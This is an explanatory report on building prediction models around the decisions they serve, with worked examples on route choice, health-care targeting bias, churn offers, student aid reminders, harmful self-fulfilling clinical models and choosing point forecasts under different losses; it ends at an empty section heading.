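# Building prediction models around the decision they serve

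## Forecasts, actions and losses

A prediction model is a rule that turns what someone knows about a case into a forecast of something they do not know yet. Most people want a forecast to help them decide what to do. A grid operator forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand to decide which generators to run, and a shop forecasts sales to decide how much to order. The usual practice is to fit a model so that its forecasts are as close as possible to what happened, and then, in a separate step, to choose the best action taking the forecasts as given. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and logistics, call this predict-then-optimize.

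Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, grant that a perfect model would also be the best one to act on. But they argue that because all models make errors, whoever builds one is choosing, knowingly or not, which errors to accept. Only some errors change what the user does, which raises the question of whether the builder should take the user's decision into account, and if so at what stage.

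### A driver and two routes

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for doctoral students and researchers, starts with a traveller who can take either of two routes to a destination. This report calls them the main road and the side road, and expresses Liu's costs in hours. The main road always takes one hour, while the time on the side road varies with the weather and travel conditions.

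The *features*, written $x$, are whatever the driver can observe before setting off, such as the hour and the weather report. The *target* is the quantity the model predicts, here the side road's cost $y$, and the *forecast* $\hat y$ is the model's estimate of it. The *action* is the choice of road. The *outcome* is the side road's actual cost that day, which the driver learns only after choosing a road.

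Since the driver doesn't know the outcome, the most complete forecast would be a *probability distribution*, a list of the possible costs with a probability for each. Suppose that on a day like today the side road takes half an hour with probability 0.8 and two and a half hours with probability 0.2. Its *expected cost*, the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.9 hours. That is less than 1, so a driver who holds this belief and wants to save time on average should take the side road. In general, if $L(a, y)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, the best action under a belief is the one with the lowest expected $L$. *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, summarizes this rule as "Do what's best, given what you know". The standard name for the best action, used in Gneiting's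 *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), is the Bayes act.

The driver needed only one number from the distribution, the mean of 0.9. This is a *conditional mean*, the average of the target among cases that share the same features. It is enough here because the driver's objective is a plain sum of travel times, and Liu shows that the distribution then affects the best choice only through its mean. Other decisions need a different summary. For example, a shop deciding how much stock to order typically needs a *quantile* of demand. A quantile is the value that the target stays at or below with a stated probability, so a trip on the side road takes longer than the 90% quantile of its travel time on at most one day in ten.

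Now the driver acts, the day unfolds, and one can ask what the imperfect forecast cost. *Decision loss*, which many authors call regret, is the cost of the action taken on the forecast minus the cost of the best action had the truth been known. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced the version that most later work uses:

$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

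Here $c$ lists the true costs, in this case $(1, y)$, and $\hat c$ lists the forecast costs. The vector $w$ records the choice, with a 1 for the road taken and a 0 for the other, and $w^*(\hat c)$ is the choice that would be best if the forecast were right. The first term is the true cost of the road the driver takes, and the second is the lowest true cost available. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever the forecast and true costs favor the same road, however much they differ.

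Even a driver who knows the exact distribution of travel times, and so always takes the side road, suffers some decision loss. Four days in five the side road takes half an hour and the loss is 0. On the fifth day it takes 2.5 hours when the main road would have taken 1, so the loss is 1.5, for an average of 0.3 per day. A driver who always took the main road would lose 0.5 on each of the four good days and nothing on the bad one, an average of 0.4. The difference of 0.1 equals the difference between the two roads' expected travel times, 1 and 0.9 hours. Liu proves in general that a better forecast can remove only the part of the loss that comes from choosing badly relative to the true mean. The remaining 0.3 comes from not knowing the day's traffic, and reducing it would require more informative features.

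### How a better fit can pick the wrong road

Suppose snow has fallen, and the side road stays slow until a plough clears it. The only feature, $x$, is the number of hours since the snow stopped. The table gives made-up costs for six trips and the forecasts from two lines, A ($\hat y = 3 - 0.6x$) and B ($\hat y = 1.3 - 0.2x$). With either line, the driver takes the side road when the forecast is below 1.

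| Hours since snow stopped | Side road's true cost | Faster road | Line A forecast | Line A decision loss | Line B forecast | Line B decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | main | 3.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | main | 2.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | side | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | side | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | side | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | side | 0.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

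Line A is the least-squares line, so no other straight line has a smaller average squared error on these six trips. Its average is 0.60, and line B's is 1.56. Line B misses the time the snowbound road takes by 1.7 hours at first and by 2.5 hours an hour later. But line A falls below 1 only after three hours and twenty minutes, so its user twice takes the main road when the side road is already clear. Line B falls below 1 after an hour and a half, and its user never chooses the wrong road.

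The trouble comes from fitting a straight line to costs that change abruptly. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when its form cannot represent the true relationship, however much data it gets. A model free to give a separate forecast for each hour would have recovered all six costs and led to the right decision every time. A straight line can fit some trips better only by fitting others worse, and squared error makes that tradeoff according to the size of the misses. The two snowbound trips have by far the largest costs, so they pull the line up, although the driver would avoid the side road on those trips whether the forecast was 1.1 or 3.6.

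In Liu's plot, the right place to switch is near $x = 1$. The least-squares line puts it at 4, while a second line with a visibly worse fit gets it about right. Elmachtoub and Grigas had earlier drawn a similar case in which both roads have uncertain costs. They generated twenty data points with $x$ between 0 and 2 and fitted one line per road. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross far from the right place. The lines chosen for low decision loss, which they say "do not remotely approximate the data", lead to the right choice on all twenty points. Any pair of lines that crosses between 0.8 and 0.9 and ranks the roads correctly on each side would do equally well. Multiplying both forecasts by ten would not change the choices, since the same road would still have the lower forecast cost.

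*Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020) repeats the exercise with decision trees, which split the range of a feature into pieces and make one forecast per piece, and finds the same problem as with straight lines. The best road changes at $x = 0.28$. A tree with a single split, trained in the usual way to reduce the error of its cost forecasts, splits elsewhere. Its forecasts lead to the same road being chosen everywhere, which is wrong for 28% of feature values.

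These are toy cases built to show that accuracy and decision quality can diverge, and they don't show how often this happens. The driver chooses wrongly only if the forecast and the true cost lie on opposite sides of 1, so the decision loss (the distance from the true cost to 1) can never exceed the forecast error. At two hours, Line A has a forecast error of 1.2 and a decision loss of 0.4. Liu gives the general form of this bound, which multiplies the error by a number that reflects how different the available actions are. A model with tiny errors everywhere therefore cannot cause large decision losses, which is one reason to agree with *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) that accuracy and decision quality "are not inherently at odds".

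### Training loss, evaluation metric and decision loss

People use the word "loss" for several things, which causes much confusion. The *training loss* is the function an algorithm minimizes to fit the model. The *evaluation metric* is the function used to compare finished forecasts, preferably on *held-out data*, which are cases the modeller set aside before fitting, since a flexible model can score well on familiar cases by memorizing them. The *decision loss* measures how bad the results are when someone acts on the forecasts. For the snowbound driver, squared error was the training loss that produced line A. A manager who compared the two lines by average absolute error would still prefer line A, 0.60 to 0.83, but line B has the lower decision loss.

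All three can be the same function, and sometimes they should be. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, advises first choosing which summary of the target to predict, then using one suitable function both to train and to evaluate the model. In practice, modellers often add a penalty to the training loss to keep a model simple, and *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (2026) points out that this can make the training and evaluation losses differ even when both use squared error. They also differ when training treats all periods alike but the model's users care mostly about its performance in a particular state of the economy.

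A badly chosen metric can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one, not just misorder similar models. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. One knew how the data arose and always reported the true conditional mean. The second forecast 5 every day, and the third forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61 respectively. But the constant forecast of 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, and the constant 5 did best on an error measured relative to the forecast. Absolute error is lowest for someone who reports the median, and the informed forecaster was reporting means. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge choose the best number for each metric, that forecaster's absolute error was 0.86, lower than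 any of the others.

Two views of what a loss is underlie these mix-ups. On one view, the problem determines the loss. The Carnegie Mellon lecture gives examples: whether the patient lived, what the treatment cost, how much money a transaction made. It also warns that decision theory does not help anyone choose among such losses; someone who knows the application has to do that. On the other view, a loss is a tool that the modeller picks because an algorithm can minimize it. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) says that most learning algorithms minimize a *surrogate loss* in place of the loss the task calls for, because the task's loss is too hard to compute with or lacks the smoothness the algorithms need.

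Most training algorithms improve a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Squared error slopes nearly everywhere, but decision loss stays flat until a decision changes and then jumps, so between jumps these algorithms have no slope to follow. In the table, lowering line A by 0.1 moves no forecast across 1, so no decision changes and the total decision loss stays at 0.8. Lowering it by slightly more than 0.2 makes the driver switch roads at three hours, and the loss drops at once to 0.4. The lecture draws the same contrast for yes-or-no events. When an event has a 90% chance, counting wrong calls scores a stated probability of 0.6 the same as 0.9, while log loss, a smooth penalty based on the probability given to the actual outcome, is lowest at exactly 0.9.

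The two views are compatible as long as the tool serves the problem. Theorists require that minimizing a surrogate loss also reduce the loss that matters. Squared error meets this requirement for the driver if the model can take any shape, because minimizing it then yields the conditional mean, and choosing by the conditional mean gives the right road. It fails when the model must be a straight line, as line A shows. Much of the disagreement over whether to train for accuracy or for decisions is about which of these situations a modeller is in, and this is seldom obvious with real data.

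### Where the decision can enter

A decision can shape a model at four points, which the following sections cover in order. The first is the quantity to predict. For example, a driver with a train to catch may care less about the side road's travel time than about whether it exceeds one hour. The second is the summary of that quantity, such as a mean, a quantile or a full distribution. The third is the evaluation metric used to choose among finished models. The fourth is the training loss, where decision-focused learning replaces forecast error with decision loss or a surrogate for it.

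## Choosing the quantity to predict

The driver in the last section wanted to know how long the side road would take, and the record of past trips contained that number. Most modellers have a harder task because the quantity they care about may not be in any database, so they train on a *label*, a recorded value that stands in for it. Even a perfectly recorded outcome may be the wrong target, because someone deciding whether to act on a case needs to know what the action would change, which can differ greatly from what would happen without it. Choosing a target therefore means checking whether the label represents what matters and whether the decision depends on the outcome or on the effect of the action.

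### When cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to score patients and identify those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined medical records and the scores from one widely used algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

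The score forecast spending almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their laboratory results also indicated worse diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. The score missed this difference because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce this gap in spending, and testing its accuracy on spending will not reveal the problem. Yet the Society of Actuaries had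 compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted spending.

The study's best-known figure for how much the label mattered comes from a simulated swap. The researchers replaced the least sick White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the swap relied on conditions recorded during the year the score was meant to forecast, so no real model could have matched it.

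An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues is a better guide to what a modeller could achieve. They trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label, then looked at the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
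|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label. The differences are modest on the first three measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, so a buyer comparing the models on accuracy might miss how much the choice of label matters. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost predictions reduced the measured bias by 84%.

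Healthcare Finance News carried a statement that called the researchers' conclusions misleading, on the grounds that the cost model was only one of many inputs and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. In the hospital's enrollment data, 19.2% of the patients who entered the program were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a little of the error the label introduced.

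The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it depends on diagnoses, and patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them. The argument for predicting avoidable cost is that these programs work mainly by preventing the crises that send people to hospital. Choosing between such labels requires knowledge of the program more than of statistics, much as defining the onset of the Indian monsoon (described in a later section) requires knowledge of farming.

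Obermeyer and colleagues note that a health system wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the program, and that it avoids this harder problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. Even a perfect measure of illness cannot show whether that assumption is true, because that depends on the program's effect.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Two members of that team, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, had helped draw the relevant distinction four years earlier in *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), which compares two decisions that involve rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to invest in a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

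With $a$ and $y$ again standing for the action and the outcome, let $\pi(a, y)$ be the payoff, which is what the decision maker wants to be large. The gain from doing slightly more of the action then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\pi(a,y)}{da} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a}(y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}}_{\text{causation}}$$

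The first part is what the action gains directly if the outcome stays as it is. Its size depends on $y$, so estimating it requires a forecast. For example, carrying an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The second part is what the action gains by changing the outcome. Estimating it requires the *treatment effect*, $\partial y/\partial a$, which is the change in the outcome that the action causes. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its second part is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it changes the weather, so its first part is zero if we ignore the dancers' fee. The driver choosing between two roads faced the same kind of problem as the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since one car does not noticeably change the traffic.

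Kleinberg and colleagues give hip and knee replacement as a real example of an umbrella decision. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months of painful recovery, so it is worth having only for someone who lives long enough to enjoy the new joint. They trained a model on the records of 65,395 patients insured by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth the model ranked as riskiest. In a simulation of all of Medicare, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients of median risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

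To make this a pure prediction problem, the researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients most likely to die were those in the most pain, who would gain most from a new joint. If so, a forecast of survival alone would not have been enough to choose who should have surgery. But visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

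### Four customers and an offer

Companies that sell subscriptions often try to reduce *churn*, the loss of customers, by predicting who is likely to leave and sending those customers an offer. This treats the decision as an umbrella problem, in which the action doesn't affect the predicted outcome, even though the offer is meant to change whether the customer leaves.

Suppose a phone company has four customers, can send a discount to two of them, and knows exactly how likely each one is to leave with and without the offer. The numbers are made up.

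| Customer | Chance of leaving without the offer | Chance of leaving with the offer | Reduction due to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Ben | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Chloe | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Dev | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

If the company does nothing, it can expect to lose 2.00 customers. If it sends offers to Ana and Ben, who are the most likely to leave, it can expect to lose 2.03. Ana has more or less decided to leave, and Ben had forgotten he was paying for the service until the message reminded him. If the company sends the offers to Chloe and Dev, who respond best, it can expect to lose 1.70, slightly fewer than the 1.73 it can expect to lose if it sends them to all four. Stochastic Solutions, an analytics vendor, calls customers like Chloe "persuadables" and customers like Ben "sleeping dogs".

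The company's forecasts of who will leave were exactly right in this example, so making them more accurate would not have helped. It was answering the wrong question. The right target is the difference between the last two probabilities for each customer. Statisticians write the outcome with the action as $y_1$ and without it as $y_0$, and call the average difference among cases with the same features the *conditional average treatment effect*:

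$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y_1 - y_0 \mid x\,]$$

The ranking should also account for what each customer is worth and what the offer costs. If a customer who stays is worth $200 and an offer costs $20, the offer pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of leaving by more than 10 percentage points, so only Chloe should get one. But if keeping Dev is worth $1,000, cutting his chance of leaving by 5 points is worth $50, so he should get one too. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* presents a method that ranks customers by the extra profit an offer would bring after its cost. In two field experiments, this method led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

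### How to score a targeting rule

In practice no company can fill in that table. Chloe either gets the offer or she doesn't, so the company sees only one of her two outcomes. It can check a churn forecast against what each customer did, but it can't check an estimate of Chloe's treatment effect this way.

Random assignment gets around this. Suppose the company flips a coin for every customer and sends the offer on heads. It now wants to know how well it would have done under some rule, such as sending offers only to customers under thirty. Among the younger customers it looks at those who got heads, and among the older ones at those who got tails. These customers received exactly what the rule would have given them, and because the coin chose them, they are a fair sample of everyone in their age group. In general, let $r(x)$ be 1 if the rule would treat a case and 0 if not, let $t$ record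 whether the case actually got the treatment, and let $p(x)$ be the probability with which the experiment assigned it. The average outcome under the rule is

$$V(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x)\,\frac{t}{p(x)}\,y \;+\; \bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)\,\frac{1-t}{1-p(x)}\,y \,\right]$$

The formula leaves out cases whose actual treatment disagrees with the rule. Dividing by the probability of the treatment given makes the remaining cases also count for the ones left out. If a fair coin decided the treatment, each remaining case counts twice. Analysts can use one experiment to score as many rules as they like, as long as they score each one on held-out cases.

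Ordinary company records don't allow this. If staff made offers mainly to customers who had complained, the customers with offers were already more likely to leave, and the offers will look harmful even if they helped. An analyst can sometimes correct for this, but only if the records include everything that influenced both who got an offer and who left. And if a certain kind of customer never got an offer, the records contain nothing about how such customers respond to one.

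Eva Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) used data from two experiments to compare ranking customers by their risk of leaving with ranking them by "lift", meaning how favorably they would respond to a retention offer. One experiment added a gift to a membership organization's renewal notice, and the other offered a wireless provider's customers recharge credit by text message (American Marketing Association). Harvard Business Review (2021) puts the number of customers at over 14,000. In simulations on both datasets, targeting by lift reduced churn more than targeting by risk, according to *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019). The finding is more persuasive because the two businesses are quite different, but a simulated comparison of two rules is still weaker evidence than running both campaigns side by side.

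### Reminders for student aid

American students who receive federal financial aid have to renew their application every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioral-science organization, tested whether emails and text messages would get more community college students to renew by a June deadline. They randomly assigned half of 25,167 students to receive the messages in 2017, and 86% of 40,638 students in 2018. The messages raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

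Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked which students the university should have messaged if it could have messaged only some. They worked mainly with the 2017 data, which had the larger control group. To predict outcomes, they trained a model on students who had received no messages and used it to estimate each student's probability of renewing anyway. To predict effects, they used a *causal forest*, which builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree splits the students into groups whose responses to the messages differ as much as possible. The forest estimates the effect on a new student by comparing treated and untreated students who often land in the same groups as that student.

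They scored each rule on held-out students, using a refinement of the formula above. Writing to nobody would have given a renewal rate of 36.5%. Writing to a random half of the students would have achieved half of the gain from writing to everyone. Writing to the half least likely to renew, which many people would consider the obvious policy, would have raised the rate to about 38.5%, less than a third of the full gain. Writing to the half with the largest effects according to the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%, or 68% of the full gain (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%).

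Targeting the students whom an accurate forecast rated least likely to renew therefore worked less well than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think these students were also hard to persuade, and that a mild reminder works best on people who were already close to acting. Some of the students unlikely to renew had dropped out during the year, and the messages had a smaller effect on those dropouts. A college that might still want to write to the least likely students first, because it cares more about getting aid to them, has a reason to give each success among them more weight, as the phone company did with Dev's $1,000. But there will be few successes to weight if the messages barely affect those students.

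### When ranking by outcome works better

The same experiment also provides the best argument for predicting the outcome instead of the effect. Athey and colleagues reversed the obvious policy and wrote first to the students *most* likely to renew. If the university could write to a large share of students, this policy beat the causal forest, even though it relied only on a forecast of renewal and the causal forest was designed to estimate the effect of the messages.

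This can happen because effects are harder to estimate than outcomes. If 1,000 students get no messages and about 37% renew, their renewal rate estimates the underlying probability with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the effect of the messages requires splitting the students into two groups of 500, messaging only one, and subtracting one renewal rate from the other, which doubles the standard error to about 3 points. The quantity of interest is also smaller, since students with above-median predicted effects responded only about three to five points more strongly than the rest.

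Suppose that the messages raise renewal by 6 points in one such group of 1,000 and by 4 points in another. With errors of that size, an experiment would rank the two groups in the wrong order about a third of the time. If the first group also has a renewal rate of 50% and the second 20%, that difference is easy to detect, and ranking the groups by renewal rate would give the right order almost every time, without estimating any effect. But if the second group had the larger effect, the same ranking would be wrong almost every time. More data would reduce the errors in the estimated effects, but would not correct an outcome forecast that ranks the groups in the wrong order.

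Athey and colleagues cite Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), who compared the two approaches in theory and on data and also found that ranking by predicted outcome can do better when estimates of effects are noisy. The conditions are fairly demanding, since the outcome must be much easier to predict than the effect, and cases with higher (or lower) predicted outcomes must respond more. It helps if the experiment is small or the effects vary little, because differences in effects are then hard to estimate directly. Athey and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the student data, changing how much the effects varied. The causal forest did best when effects varied a great deal, while a simple model built on the outcome forecast did well when they varied little. Halving the number of students made the causal forest do worse relative to the simple model.

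That simple model was also the best performer on the real data. It uses the outcome forecast as an ingredient, and lets the experiment determine what the messages add:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x,t)}{1-P(y=1 \mid x,t)} = \alpha(x) + \beta t$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ comes from the forecast of who would renew anyway, and $\beta$ is a single number for the effect of the messages, which multiply every student's odds of renewing by the same factor. If the factor were 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of renewing would go to 60%, a gain of 10 points. A student at 10% would gain about 4 points and one at 90% about 3, so the model ranks students with middling chances highest. Writing to the top-ranked half would have achieved about 75% of the full gain. The interval for that figure, 67% to 84%, overlaps with the causal forest's, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

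Targeting by risk still needs an experiment to justify it. Before the data came in, there were plausible arguments for starting with either the least likely or the most likely students. Randomizing the messages showed that one policy did worse than chance and the other did well.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Acting on the wrong target wasted money in the customer example, but in medicine the consequences can be worse, and the usual checks can miss them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the center decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients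 with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumors are the ones that respond to it.

To see how this affects the model's apparent accuracy, suppose half the patients have each kind of tumor and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind. The survival rates below are made up. The last column gives the *AUC*, a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

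| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumors | Survival, fast-growing tumors | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumors | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will do badly, and the center makes them do worse by acting on that prediction. One patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived, but the model's AUC rises, so someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the rollout had succeeded.

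A clinic can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is helping patients. Suppose its high-risk patients have a 40% chance of a heart attack without treatment, its low-risk patients have a 10% chance, and the two groups are the same size. If the clinic uses a model to find the high-risk patients and gives them a drug that halves their risk, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The AUC falls because the drug is working, but a clinic that retires models when their accuracy declines would withdraw this one.

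van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general problem in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and the new policy reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC cannot fall, and if doctors had previously treated everyone, the policy does harm. How accurate the model was on historical data makes no difference to this. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

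Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal a discrepancy in the radiotherapy example, where the model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But it would also reveal one for the heart drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that was well calibrated before doctors started using it stays so only if using it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. Good calibration afterwards therefore means that the model made no difference to patients' outcomes, and poor calibration does not show whether it helped or harmed them.

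These proofs, simulations and invented patients show that the harm is possible and that standard monitoring can miss it, but not how often it happens. Doctors do make decisions of this form, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical case, involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts they have less than a 10% chance of survival, their survival may fall further. The hospital would also not notice if ECMO improved enough to save them, because none of them would be getting it.

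Retraining on the new data makes this worse, since deaths caused by withholding treatment now count as evidence that the patients were beyond help. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop, but the model would still predict the same quantity. Even if it were trained only on historical records that no prediction had influenced, it would still have recommended that the cancer center withhold radiotherapy from the wrong patients.

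Both the center's rule and the one for joint replacement give treatment to the patients whom a model expects to live longest. But patients benefit from a new hip only if they live long enough to use it, whereas radiotherapy is meant to help them live longer. When treatment changes the outcome, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting what would happen to each patient with and without it, or estimating the treatment effect directly. To test whether giving doctors a model helps patients, they favor a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the rollout is less reliable, because other things in the hospital may also have changed.

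## Which summary of an uncertain quantity a decision needs

A forecaster who has the right target and knows its whole distribution may still have to report a single number, and more than one number could summarise that distribution. Suppose a stall at a one-day festival sells printed programmes, and the target is the number of people who will want one. Demand is usually near 100, but good weather or a popular act could triple it. A common model for lopsided quantities is the *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If demand has a median of 100 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, it falls between 45 and 223 about two-thirds of the time.

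Suppose also that the stallholder knows all this exactly, so more data would add nothing. The best forecast could still be 53, 100, 138 or 279, depending on what errors cost.

### Four costs, four forecasts

Start with squared error. For any forecast $\hat y$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat y - y)^2] = (\hat y - \mathbb{E}[y])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y)$$

The variance, $\operatorname{Var}(y)$, measures how widely demand spreads around its mean, and the forecast does not affect it. The other part is zero when the forecast equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast. For a log-normal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here the mean is 100 × $e^{0.32}$, or about 138. It is well above the median because a few very busy festivals raise it.

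With absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 100. Raising the forecast by one programme increases the error by one if demand turns out to be lower than the forecast and reduces it by one if demand turns out to be higher. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as demand is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which is true until the forecast reaches the median.

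The same reasoning works when errors in one direction cost more. Suppose each unit of over-forecasting costs $o$ and each unit of under-forecasting costs $u$, and let $F(\hat y)$ be the probability that demand is at or below $\hat y$. Raising the forecast by one unit adds $o$ with probability $F(\hat y)$ and saves $u$ with probability $1-F(\hat y)$. These balance when

$$o\,F(\hat y) = u\,\bigl(1-F(\hat y)\bigr), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad F(\hat y)=\frac{u}{u+o}$$

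So the best forecast is the $u/(u+o)$ quantile, which is the median again when the two costs are equal. If running short costs nine times as much as having too many, the best forecast is the 90% quantile, which is 279.

The 53 comes from *mean absolute percentage error*, which divides each error by the actual outcome before averaging. If the stallholder forecasts 100, the error is 100% when demand is 50 but only 50% when demand is 200. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while the percentage error of one that is too high has no upper limit. Dividing by the outcome is equivalent to giving each possible outcome $y$ a weight of $1/y$, so the best forecast is the median of the reweighted distribution, which Gneiting calls the −1-median. For this log-normal it is 100 × $e^{-0.64}$, or about 53. Dividing by the forecast instead raises the best forecast to about 190.

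Gneiting's simulated asset, described earlier, is an extreme case of this. Its value was often close to zero, so the best strategy under percentage error was to forecast 0.0000000001 every day. Percentage error was nonetheless a common measure in business. In the three most recent business surveys Gneiting collected, from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it to evaluate forecasts, and no more than 10% used squared error.

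Minimizing absolute error can also lead to bad decisions. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) points to products that sell only occasionally. If a product sells nothing on most days, its median daily demand is zero, so the forecast that minimizes absolute error is zero every day, and a shop that relied on it would never stock the product.

Modellers can also switch from one summary to another without noticing. Many fit skewed quantities on a logarithmic scale, using squared error, and then convert the forecasts back. For the stall this gives the median, 100, because the mean of the logarithm of demand is the logarithm of the median. That forecast is 27% too low for someone who wanted the mean. The economist Clive Granger thought it implausible that the same loss function would suit both a quantity and a transformation of it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Loss Functions*.

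The choice among the usual accuracy measures matters little when the distribution is narrow and nearly symmetric. If the logarithm of demand had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the best forecasts under percentage, absolute and squared error would be 99, 100 and 100.5. Such small differences may partly explain why Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, saw little evidence that matching the loss used for fitting to the one used for evaluation would change how forecasting methods compare. A decision with lopsided costs would still need a different number, such as the 90% quantile, which would be 114.

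### How many to order

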